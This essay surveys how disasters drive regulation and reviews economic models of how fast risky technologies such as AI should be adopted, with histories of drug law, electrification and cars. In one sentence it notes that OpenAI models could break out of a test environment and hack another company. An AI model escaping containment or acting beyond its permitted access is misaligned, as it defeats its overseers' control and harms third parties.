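Most of these tests are about budgets, inflation and markets, and they may not apply to rules for dangerous technologies. Historians have written more about such rules. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, traces crisis-driven regulation back to the mining accidents, railroad accidents and cholera outbreaks of the nineteenth century. Later examples include the American radio law passed after the sinking of the Titanic and the 1966 car safety law passed after a public scandal.

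Lists like this can mislead because they start from well-known laws and look for the disaster behind each one. Estimating how often disasters lead to laws also requires looking at disasters that led to none. *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues at Duke University, compares how rich democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Their responses ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to stronger incentives, new agencies and stricter standards. The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), describes its many examples as only "arguably" driven by crises.

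Disasters can lead to different amounts of reform, as two American oil spills show. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Public outrage ended a deadlock in Congress that, by Birkland's count, had lasted fourteen years, and Congress passed a major oil pollution law in 1990. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and caused a much larger spill. The government broke up the agency that had both promoted and regulated offshore drilling, but Congress passed no comparable law on drilling safety. One likely reason for the difference is that by 1989 Congress had been debating oil spill bills for years and had legislation close to ready.

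Disasters can also lead to bad rules. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argued in 1999 that alarm about a risk can spread because people hear others express fear and conclude that the danger is serious. Politicians then spend a great deal on a risk that may be small. One of their main examples was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built on buried chemical waste. The outcry there helped create a costly national program to clean up waste sites, although the evidence that the waste had harmed residents' health was weak. An institution that has to act quickly after an AI accident could make the same mistake, especially if it has no staff who can judge the size of the risk.

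### The American drug law of 1938

The history of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 shows what quiet years and a disaster each contributed, because Congress had more than four years to work on the bill before the disaster. The previous law, from 1906, gave the federal government no authority to review a drug before its maker sold it, as USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* explains.

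Reform of the food and drug law began without a disaster. In early 1933 Walter Campbell, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), went to see Rexford Tugwell, an adviser to the new president, Franklin Roosevelt. According to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, Campbell explained the agency's limits on lead arsenate residues on fruit, then described other faults in the law. Roosevelt authorized a revision the same day. In Kingdon's terms, an election had opened a policy window. But industry fiercely opposed the bill that followed a few weeks later, and Congress did not pass it.

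The FDA tried to win over the public with an exhibit of harmful or fraudulent products that were still legal to sell. A reporter called it the "American Chamber of Horrors". According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the two sides had resolved most of their differences by 1937, but Congress had stalled.

In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for treating infections. The company dissolved it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, without testing whether the mixture was safe, and the law did not require such a test. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) puts the number of patients who died from taking it at 105, and USP at 107. Many were children. According to the advocacy group ACSH, mothers of the victims wrote to Roosevelt, and women's organizations campaigned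 for the strongest possible law. Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, less than nine months after the first deaths.

By the end of the quiet years, Congress had a broad bill that was nearly ready to pass. The final act covered cosmetics and medical devices as well as drugs, and required drug labels to carry adequate directions for safe use. Congress would have struggled to write all of this and negotiate it with industry in a few months. But the time also helped the bill's opponents. The original version would have let the FDA police false advertising of drugs, but by 1938 Congress had given that job to the Federal Trade Commission, which advertisers preferred.

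The deaths got the bill through Congress, and according to an FDA history, the outcry also reshaped its drug provisions to prevent a similar disaster. The most important new requirement was that manufacturers had to prove a drug was safe before selling it. The bill lacked this requirement in early 1937, so passing it then would probably not have prevented the poisonings. People already knew that an untested drug could be poisonous, and a simple test on animals would have revealed the danger, but there had not been enough political support to make companies do the tests.

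If sulfa drugs had arrived two years later, Congress might have finished its bill first. That would have counted as a reform, but the same company could still have sold the same poison, because the bill didn't require safety tests. The delay would have saved lives only if somebody had used it to persuade Congress to require them, which nobody had managed in the previous four years.

Once the requirement existed, the FDA could use it without waiting for another disaster at home. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate and refused to approve it. Doctors then discovered that the drug had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. In 1962 Congress strengthened the law again by requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. Senator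 Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was in trouble until news of the mainly foreign disaster reached the American public and created pressure to pass it.

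## Economic models of how fast a new technology should spread

Several economists have modeled how fast a risky technology should spread, and their answers depend largely on whether they assume that people learn about its dangers by waiting or by using it. Both happened with thalidomide. The United States escaped most of the harm because an official held the drug back, but Americans could learn of the danger by waiting only because Europeans were already taking it.

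Other economists ask how fast firms should automate when displaced workers need years to find a new occupation, leaving aside any danger from the technology.

Nearly all of these models concern how quickly firms should adopt a technology, and assume a given rate at which inventors improve it. They are therefore a better guide to limiting the use of AI than to slowing its development at the frontier.

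### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each able to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back.

In one model, nobody knows at the start whether a new technology will cause a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year, so each year without one is mild evidence that the technology is safe. In a numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

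A sector should switch when

*extra output this year > p × λ × η × cost of being stuck*

Here *p* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming (5% in the example), and *η* is the chance that a sector can't switch back to the old technology (50%). The loss from being unable to switch back is today's value of all the future damage, minus what the new technology still produces, plus what the old one would have produced. The three chances multiply to 0.5% a year at the start and about 0.2% after 20 years without a disaster. As that number falls and the new technology's productivity lead over the old one grows, more sectors should adopt the new technology, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

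In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, no sector should switch for about 18 years, partly because the two technologies start out equally good. Adoption then accelerates and is complete after a little over 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the first sectors should switch after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60.

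A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's output, because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful. Suppose the yearly damage in a sector would be three times the technology's output. If the sector is stuck with the technology, the net loss is twice that output every year, forever. With future losses discounted at 4% a year, the total loss equals 143 years of current output if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and 1,000 years if it improves by 3.8%. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on a growth rate very close to the discount rate. If damage is smaller than output, a faster-improving technology should spread faster.

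The long wait depends on two assumptions. The first is that firms may be unable to reverse adoption. If they could always switch back, *η* would be zero, and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better. The second is that evidence about danger arrives at the same rate whether or not anybody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, or that early use might add to the risk, but leave both possibilities to later work. They also note that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

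Without regulation, firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damage in every sector. A government might therefore do better to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until enough years have passed without damage.

### Learning by doing

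*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans 2025) shows that the best rate of adoption depends heavily on how people learn about harms. In its main model, evidence of harm comes only from use, and wider use makes any harm more likely to show up. If people learn this way, they find out nothing about harms by waiting to adopt the technology.

A numerical example shows why this can favor faster adoption. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 30 in each period it is used. Using it for one period loses 0.5 on average, so a government that expected to learn nothing would not adopt it. But full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the government can then use it in the second period only if it is not. That second period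 is worth 6.5 on average, so adopting the technology at the start brings an average net gain of 6.

Now suppose that adoption is permanent. Full use would lose 0.5 in each period, because the government could no longer act on what it learned. The best choice is to allow a little under half of the possible uses, which gives the government a fair chance of discovering any harm and limits the losses if the technology proves harmful. This choice is worth about 1 on average, ignoring discounting.

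Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for the process that Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with a world where people learn nothing. An optimist here is someone who thinks the technology is worth using on present evidence, and a pessimist is anyone who doesn't.

| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
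|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the lab, over time | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

Lab learning describes drug trials and building codes well, because a drug or a beam behaves much the same in the world as in a test. Gans thinks it works less well for AI that interacts with human behavior. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but still change how people behave once everyone uses it.

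Some of AI's problems seem to be discoverable before release, and others only through use. OpenAI did not have to release its models to the public to find out that they could break out of a test environment and hack another company. But lab tests could not have shown a school system how its pupils would use a chatbot over several years, or a labor ministry which occupations employers would stop hiring for. If so, delay is more useful for learning about dangerous capabilities than about effects on jobs and schools. This supports OpenAI's case for gradual release, but mainly where people can undo what they have adopted.

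Regulators can sometimes get evidence from limited use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either allow a new algorithm's immediate release or require a trial in a restricted setting, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Ordinary taxes on harm work less well in their model because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

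### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning, from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. In the model, a company chooses how far to scale up, in development or in deployment, and can't scale back down. What it learns from scaling may depend on how much time has passed, and vice versa, since a side effect of large-scale use might take several years to appear. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and is more willing to take risks than society is because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains.

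They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company can scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows at the time. The company pays no tax or penalty below the cap, and may not go above it. For example, a regulator might let developers double the size of their largest training run this year, then set next year's cap after seeing how the larger models behaved. If the results were bad, it could leave the cap unchanged.

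The paper's first theorem is that no policy, including a tax, gives society a better worst-case result than the cap when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how much it likes risk. The worst case is a company with no private knowledge, which goes straight up to the cap, just as the regulator would have done. A company that stays below the cap has a reason, such as the chance that bad news will soon arrive. Because the company minds risk less than society does, caution that is worthwhile for the company is also worthwhile for society.

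The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A government might announce a rule and find a year later that another would serve it better, and companies that expected this would adjust their behavior to influence the new rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and never leaves the regulator with a better alternative later. The proof assumes that the technology has a finite number of possible levels, a mild restriction.

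In these results, the right cap need not be low, and it might never slow anybody down if the regulator has good reason to think the technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. The results assume that the regulator can observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap. The model also has only one company, so no rival can overtake it from a country without a speed limit.

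A short extension of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model comes closer than the other models to the argument for slowing frontier AI. It allows a harmful technology to become safe over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that this could happen because governments build institutions and carry out new legal rules, or because researchers find technical fixes. If the chance of success were 10% a year, for example, a two-year delay would have about a 19% chance of being long enough. This possibility gives the regulator a second reason to wait, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy once the regulator takes both reasons into account.

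Reform in this extension is time-driven, meaning that it happens at an assumed rate without anyone in the model deciding to do the work. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that this rate never rises as the technology grows, on the grounds that large-scale harms are harder to fix. That assumption is plausible for technical fixes, but it leaves out use-driven or harm-driven legislation, as the American drug law of 1938 partly was.

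### Workers who cannot borrow

A technology that poses no danger of disaster can still spread too fast for the workers it replaces. Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms automate too quickly if displaced workers move slowly and can't borrow much. Their argument holds even if the government doesn't care about equality.

A displaced worker typically earns much less for several years and then recovers part of the loss. The worker would like to borrow against future earnings to pay the rent, but banks are reluctant to lend to people between jobs. An extra dollar today is therefore worth far more to the worker than an extra dollar later.

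Firms discount future income at the market interest rate. At 4% interest, $2 in 15 years is worth about $1.11 today, so an investment that costs $1 now and returns $2 then looks worthwhile. It looks much worse if the dollar comes out of the wages of someone who can't borrow. In the model, automation lowers those wages early on, while much of its benefit comes later, and firms ignore this mismatch. A government can reduce the mismatch by taxing automation while workers are moving to new occupations, but it should not tax automation in the long run.

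Beraja and Zorzi estimate the gains with a more detailed model that matches wages in American occupations since 1980. In their model, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway through its transition.

The overall welfare gain is equivalent to a permanent 0.20% increase in everyone's consumption, or $120 a year for a household that spends $60,000. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. In an October 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi estimated the overall gain at about 4%, twenty times the published figure that replaced it. The change shows how sensitive such estimates are to the details of the model.

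The tax is worthwhile only because the government in the model can't give displaced workers enough money to get them through the transition. Helping these workers as much through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 for the average automated worker and would require far more than the United States budgets for workers displaced by trade. A country willing to pay for the supplements would have little reason to slow automation on these grounds.

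### Taxing use or slowing invention

A slowdown at the frontier and a tax on automation both keep machines expensive for longer, so they can protect workers' wages equally well. Lehr and Restrepo (2024) explain in *Optimal Gradualism* that the two policies have very different costs.

Suppose firms would use 1,000 machines at a cost of $100 each. A 5% tax raises the price to $105, and firms give up the 40 machines that were worth only $0 to $5 more than their $100 cost. Society loses about $100 by not using them. Firms pay $4,800 in tax on the other 960, but the government can give that money back to households.

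Now suppose there is no tax, but slower progress keeps the cost of making a machine at $105. Firms give up the same 40 machines, and the workers who compete with them earn the same wages as before. This time nobody collects the $4,800, because firms have spent it on making the machines, so society loses $4,900 instead of $100.

The gap is even wider for small changes. Halving the tax to 2.5% cuts the loss to about a quarter, or $25, because firms give up fewer machines and those machines were closer to breaking even. Halving the rise in cost from slower progress cuts the loss only by about half. A small enough tax therefore costs society almost nothing while helping displaced workers, so some tax is worthwhile. Slower progress has a substantial cost from the start, so it may or may not be worthwhile.

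Lehr and Restrepo applied their model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States and to competition from Chinese imports. They set the rate at which workers leave disrupted jobs so that the model matched earlier studies of those workers' incomes.

| | Automation of routine jobs | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who move to undisrupted work each year | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Time for half of the workers to move | 26 years | 39 years |
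| Welfare loss for workers in disrupted jobs | 1–3% | 9.5–12% |
| Best temporary tax | 7.5–10% in 1985–1995, then falling | 5–10% in 1991–2000, then falling |
| Estimated gain from slower progress | None | None |

The best tax on automation eliminates the loss to routine workers, and may leave them up to 1% better off than without the new technology. The best tax on imports still leaves the affected workers, who are 1.6% of the workforce, with a loss of somewhat less than 9%. Both taxes should fall over time because fewer people remain in the disrupted jobs. If workers can choose how hard to look for other work, the taxes should fall faster, since protecting wages in a declining occupation makes people less eager to leave it.

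With the best taxes, faster progress always raises welfare in the model, because a government that prefers a slower path can get the same effect by taxing the technology, and it keeps the revenue. Without taxes, slower progress can help if displaced workers lose a lot, move slowly, and the technology improves rapidly early on. But Lehr and Restrepo estimated no gain from slower progress in either case, even without taxes.

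Direct help for displaced workers would be better than either policy if governments could identify them, but this is hard in practice. The main American program for workers who lose their jobs to trade pays less than one extra cent per dollar of lost earnings. Lehr and Restrepo find that a temporary tax on technology is still worthwhile alongside general income taxes and benefits, because it helps people in disrupted jobs without rewarding others for working less.

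For labor markets, this is a fairly strong argument for slowing deployment rather than frontier development. Amodei's proposed tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs also act on deployment. But the argument covers only part of the case for a slowdown. In the model, the technology harms only some people's wages, so giving legislators or safety researchers more time has no value. The two estimates also come from shocks that unfolded over decades, and AI that displaced far more people within a few years might meet the conditions under which slower progress helps.

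### How many workers arrive at once

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, holds the eventual amount of automation fixed and asks what happens if it arrives sooner. Let *a* be the share of the eventual automation that firms have completed, and *k* the speed of adoption. Then

*da/dt = k × a × (1 − a)*

This gives an S-shaped curve. Adoption starts slowly, is fastest at the halfway point and slows down as firms run out of work to automate. If firms eventually automate a share *m* of all jobs, the flow of newly displaced workers is

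*F = m × k × a × (1 − a)*

The product *a × (1 − a)* is largest when *a* is one half, where it equals one quarter, so the peak flow is *m × k / 4*. Doubling the speed doubles the peak flow but does not change the total number of displaced workers.

Displaced workers join a pool *U* of people who are retraining or looking for work. Each year a proportion *r* of the pool moves into other occupations (*N*), and a proportion *x* gives up and leaves the labor force for good (*D*):

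*dU/dt = F − (r + x) × U*

*dN/dt = r × U*

*dD/dt = x × U*

The retraining rate *r* depends on institutions such as training programs, and Levy Yeyati treats it as given. The exit rate *x* rises when people lose their jobs faster than the retraining system can place them, and when wages fall in the occupations they are trying to enter.

The example is a country with 100 million workers, where AI eventually automates 35 million jobs and the retraining rate is 20% a year. The speeds of 0.15 and 0.60 in the table come from a companion paper, *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026). The exit rates are hypothetical, at 4% a year with slow adoption and 10% with fast adoption, when the system is more crowded.

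| | Slow adoption (*k* = 0.15) | Fast adoption (*k* = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of the automation | 29 years | 7 years |
| Peak number displaced in a year | 1.3 million | 5.3 million |
| Largest pool of displaced workers | 5.1 million | 12.4 million |
| Workers who leave the labor force for good | 5.8 million | 11.7 million |
| The same, if the retraining rate is 40% | 3.2 million | 7.0 million |

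The number who leave for good depends on *x / (r + x)*, the share of displaced workers who give up before they find a new occupation. This share is 4/24 with slow adoption and 10/30 with fast adoption. If the exit rate were 4% at both speeds, 5.8 million people would leave either way, though they would leave sooner with fast adoption. Faster adoption therefore does more permanent damage only because of the assumption that crowding and lower wages make people give up. That assumption is reasonable, but Levy Yeyati does not estimate how strong the effect is.

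In his own main calibration, 16.5% of the workforce eventually leaves permanently under fast adoption, compared with 8.5% under slow adoption. Wages in the remaining occupations initially fall further under fast adoption because many retrained workers enter them at once. After about 33 years, wages are higher than they would have been under slow adoption because more of the workers who could have competed for those jobs have left the workforce. Someone looking only at wages might then conclude that the fast transition had gone better.

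He argues that retraining capacity and adoption speed are complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. In the last row of the table, the country loses 5.8 million more workers under fast adoption than under slow adoption at the lower retraining rate, but only 3.8 million more at the higher rate. A country that retrains people well can therefore justify automating faster. Doubling the retraining rate also prevents the loss of 4.7 million workers when adoption is fast, compared with 2.6 million when it is slow. The true difference is probably larger, because better retraining would also reduce crowding and persuade more people to keep looking.

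Levy Yeyati concludes that governments should invest in retraining and then let adoption speed up. He thinks they should do so before the peak, because the pressure to give up is greatest when the system is most crowded.

Slower adoption helps in this model even if institutions never improve, because the same training programs handle the same people over a longer period and fewer of them give up. Starting the process two years later at the same speed would barely help unless somebody used the delay to expand retraining, since the same number of people would need it over the same number of years. A brief pause at the frontier might only delay the start in this way, and it would help even less if firms used the pause to automate with the models they already had.

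Delay can also make the transition harder. In *Too Old to Adjust*, older workers complete retraining at 60% of the rate of younger ones and give up more readily. The best adoption speed is about 0.35 if three-quarters of displaced workers are young, and about 0.24 if only 35% are. If a country's workforce is aging, delaying automation means the workers it displaces will be older. Levy Yeyati finds that this could justify earlier adoption, but only under conditions that are hard to meet with realistic numbers for rich countries.

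### What the models assume about governments

Governments in these models learn, enforce rules and set taxes more reliably than real ones do. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the government gets evidence about danger at the same rate every year, even if it never funds an agency to look for it. In Gans's model, a government that finds a reversible technology harmful stops its use in the next period, whereas American states took decades to act on industrial injuries. Gans notes that a delay needs other policies to ensure that learning happens, but his formal model leaves them out.

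The models of displaced workers take most institutions as fixed. In Beraja and Zorzi's model and in Lehr and Restrepo's, the government adjusts taxes as the transition proceeds. In Levy Yeyati's, it can choose to improve retraining. None of these governments has to win a vote or overcome a lobby before it acts.

None of the models discussed here allows for a government that wastes the time a delay gives it. Suppose again that, in Koh and Sanguanmoo's extension, the chance of making a technology safe is 10% a year. A technology that reaches a dangerous level in four years then has a 33% chance of being safe by that point, and one that takes six years has a 45% chance. But if slower progress made legislators relax, and the annual chance fell to 5%, the six-year technology would have only a 26% chance. Koh and Sanguanmoo rule this case out by assuming that the chance of a fix never rises with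 the technology's scale.

Economists have fitted some of these models to data on workers and wages, but not to data on governments. Beraja and Zorzi, and Lehr and Restrepo, use the wages and earnings of American workers who faced automation or Chinese competition. Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey in which the median AI expert put the existential risk from AI at about 10%, then doubled that to 20% to cover lesser disasters. Levy Yeyati suggests comparing countries that expanded retraining before or during rapid adoption with countries that adopted just as fast without doing so, but he leaves that test for later work.

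## Electrification and the automobile

Electricity and the car both took decades to spread, so they offer some evidence about what institutions do when they have time to adapt. American factories took more than forty years to switch to electric motors. Cars spread faster in the United States, while British law limited road vehicles to walking pace for three decades.

### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

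In 1990 the economic historian Paul David published *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a paper on why productivity was barely growing even though companies had bought many computers. He argued that someone in 1900 could have made the same complaint about the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Thomas Edison had opened a power station in New York in 1882, and a factory probably first used an electric motor the following year. But *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) finds that electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machines in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share in 1919 at just over 50%.

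Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the factory floor. Belts connected this shaft to shorter ones, and those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a break in the main shaft stopped every machine in the room.

Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some adopted *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, an early example, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting. The last step was *unit drive*, with a motor on each machine and no shafts.

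Energy savings were a minor attraction. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel was only 0.5–3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was at most about 0.75% of total costs. Unit drive was worth much more because it let managers rearrange the factory. They could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had been, and put up lighter, single-story buildings. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

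By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to win for nearly all large tools, yet group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926. Cost caused much of the delay. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. David and Wright add that it seldom paid to scrap a factory that still worked.

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) shows the same obstacles in factory records from North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Steam-powered factories were more likely to switch than those whose owners had already invested in water power. Corporations were more likely to switch than partnerships and sole owners, who probably found it harder to raise the money. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped, but only within about 30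 km.

The big productivity gains came in the 1920s. Power had become cheaper and investment was high. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier. Firms now built new plants around the electric motor. For three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and Damron cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of that productivity growth.

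Engineers knew the best way to use electric motors about twenty years before most factories did it. If motors had stopped improving in 1904, most of the upheaval in factories would still have happened. Similarly, if AI models stopped improving now, most of the upheaval from models that companies have bought but not yet reorganized their work around may still happen. Slower progress in power generation would have mattered more, because larger and more efficient stations lowered prices after about 1914 and sped up the final phase of electrification.

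David (2000) writes in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a technology as broad as electricity needs new skills, new forms of legal property and new regulatory frameworks, and he thinks these typically take decades to put in place. If so, electricity spread slowly partly because institutions were slow to change, and those decades were not spare time that lawmakers could have used to get ahead of it.

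### Insurers and the wiring codes

New York's fire insurers adopted the first American rules for electric wiring in 1881, the year before Edison's New York power station opened. In May, Edison had assured them that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire", in a letter that *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* reprints. New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year. The insurers' short list of requirements, adopted on 19 October, survives as the New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"*. The requirements included wires with 50% more capacity than the lights needed and a double coating of insulation.

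Early harm led to early rules when the people who bore it had the power to write them. Insurers could move this fast because they paid for the fires and could set conditions for a policy without a legislature's permission. Employers had usually escaped paying for injured workers, and half a century of injuries did not persuade them to support a compensation law.

A single national code took another sixteen years. In August 1890, representatives of fourteen insurance organizations met the main electrical companies in Cape May, New Jersey, and set up a joint bureau to write one. They finished a code, but the bureau's president never called another meeting, and insurers went on revising the rules without the electrical companies. William Brophy, who spoke for the electric light industry, described this at the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in March 1896. *125 and Counting*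 (Earley, 2021) reports that the country had five incompatible codes by then, which made it hard to design products or train electricians for a national market.

The 1896 delegates combined the best parts of the existing codes with parts of German and English rules, then sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe. The draft became the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897. Although fire had prompted the first rules, the national code came about because more people were using electricity, and conflicting rules had done little damage while few people had it.

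Delegates didn't expect the code to last. "We cannot make a rule today that will last for twenty years," said C. H. Wilmerding, president of the National Electric Light Association. He also complained that power companies often had to throw out stock when the rules changed. Another speaker worried about overly strict rules, which he thought had made the business stagnate in London.

Later revisions to the electrical code depended heavily on what rule-makers learned from people's homes. *Some History of Residential Wiring Practices in the U.S.* (Dini, 2006) traces how the rules on outlets tightened as families bought more appliances. In 1933 the code recommended that no point on the wall of a main room be more than 15 feet from an outlet. A 10-foot rule became compulsory in 1937, and a 6-foot rule in 1959. Householders also learned to replace blown fuses with pennies, which restored the power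 but removed the protection against fire. The 1940 code required a fuse holder that made this impossible. A committee given ten more years in the 1880s might have foreseen that people would bypass fuses, but it would have struggled to predict how many appliances they would buy.

### State utility commissions

Cities were the first governments to regulate power companies, because the companies needed permission to run wires along the streets. Early systems could not carry power far, so one city usually contained the whole business. Alternating current changed that by making long-distance transmission practical. By 1917 the smallest power plant that could generate at the lowest cost produced enough for a third of the people in an average state, according to Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*

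Massachusetts set up state regulation in 1887, but no other state followed until New York in 1905. Wisconsin and Georgia did so in 1907, and 22 more states between 1911 and 1915. (*Commission Regulation of Public Utilities* dates New York's public service commissions to 1907, when they replaced a narrower commission on gas and electricity.) The other states had the Massachusetts example throughout, so they did not need that time to learn what a commission was.

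After 1900, power companies outgrew the cities, some city officials demanded bribes, and Progressive reformers won elections. In 1906, Wisconsin legislators asked John Commons, a university professor, to prepare a law for state regulation of power companies, and they passed it the next year (Wisconsin Court System, *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*). The companies had their own reasons to want state regulation. Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, find that company leaders accepted limits on profits in return for secure local monopolies, which they expected to make borrowing cheaper. Borrowing costs fell only slightly.

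It is doubtful that customers gained from state regulation. One study found that electricity prices fell more slowly in states that adopted regulation before 1917. This could mean that the industry had captured the commissions, or that the commissions were protecting investors from corrupt cities and so encouraging them to build. Lyon and Wilson later tested the two explanations with census data from 1902 to 1937. Better protection should have led companies to build more capacity, while capture should have led them to charge more, sell less and build less. Lyon and Wilson found that investment fell substantially under state regulation, which supports the capture explanation.

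David and Wright are more favorable. They think escaping city regulation helped companies raise money and build the regional networks that made power cheap. The two views are hard to reconcile fully, though a company can become more efficient and still exploit its monopoly. The commissions were mainly use-driven because they followed the growth of the networks, and the companies that had built those networks were well placed to influence the commissions.

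### Holding companies and farms

Regional networks also created a new problem. Financiers controlled many local power companies through holding companies, which own shares in other companies. These holding companies were often stacked several layers deep. By 1932 three groups controlled nearly half of the electricity generated in the United States, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*.

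In 1928, before the stock market crash, the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the utility industry. The commission published 84 volumes of hearings and testimony. After the crash, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities went into receivership or bankruptcy. Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in August 1935, and the history on the FTC's website lists the commission's reports among the influences on the law. Investigators had built the case over a few years before and after the crash, but the bankruptcies made it hard for Congress to leave the industry alone.

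Farms had the opposite problem, too little electricity. In 1935, more than fifty years after Edison's station opened, only about 11% of American farms had power. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond explains that lines to farms could cost $2,000 a mile and served few customers, so most companies did not expect to recover the money. In May 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration as an emergency agency, and Congress gave it a ten-year lending program in 1936. By the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had electricity.

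This reform came about because farmers lacked electricity and a government fighting the Depression was willing to spend money on it. Neither use nor an accident prompted it. Waiting had done little for farmers because the obstacle was the cost of the lines, not a lack of time.

### Cars in the United States

American states began with the simplest task, recording who owned each car, which they could do without knowing what made driving dangerous. New York required owners to register their cars in 1901, and by 1918 every state issued license plates. Registration raised money and let the police trace drivers who sped off.

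Driver licensing took much longer. The table combines federal traffic figures with the dates in the Federal Highway Administration's *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997). It leaves out Alaska and Hawaii, which became states in 1959.

| Year | Registered vehicles | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | States licensing drivers (of 48) | States examining drivers (of 48) |
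|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 10 million | 13,000 | 24 | 15 | 6 |
| 1930 | 27 million | 31,000 | 15 | 22 | 13 |
| 1940 | 32 million | 33,000 | 11 | 44 | 33 |
| 1950 | 49 million | 33,000 | 7 | 47 | 42 |
| 1960 | 74 million | 36,000 | 5 | 48 | 48 |

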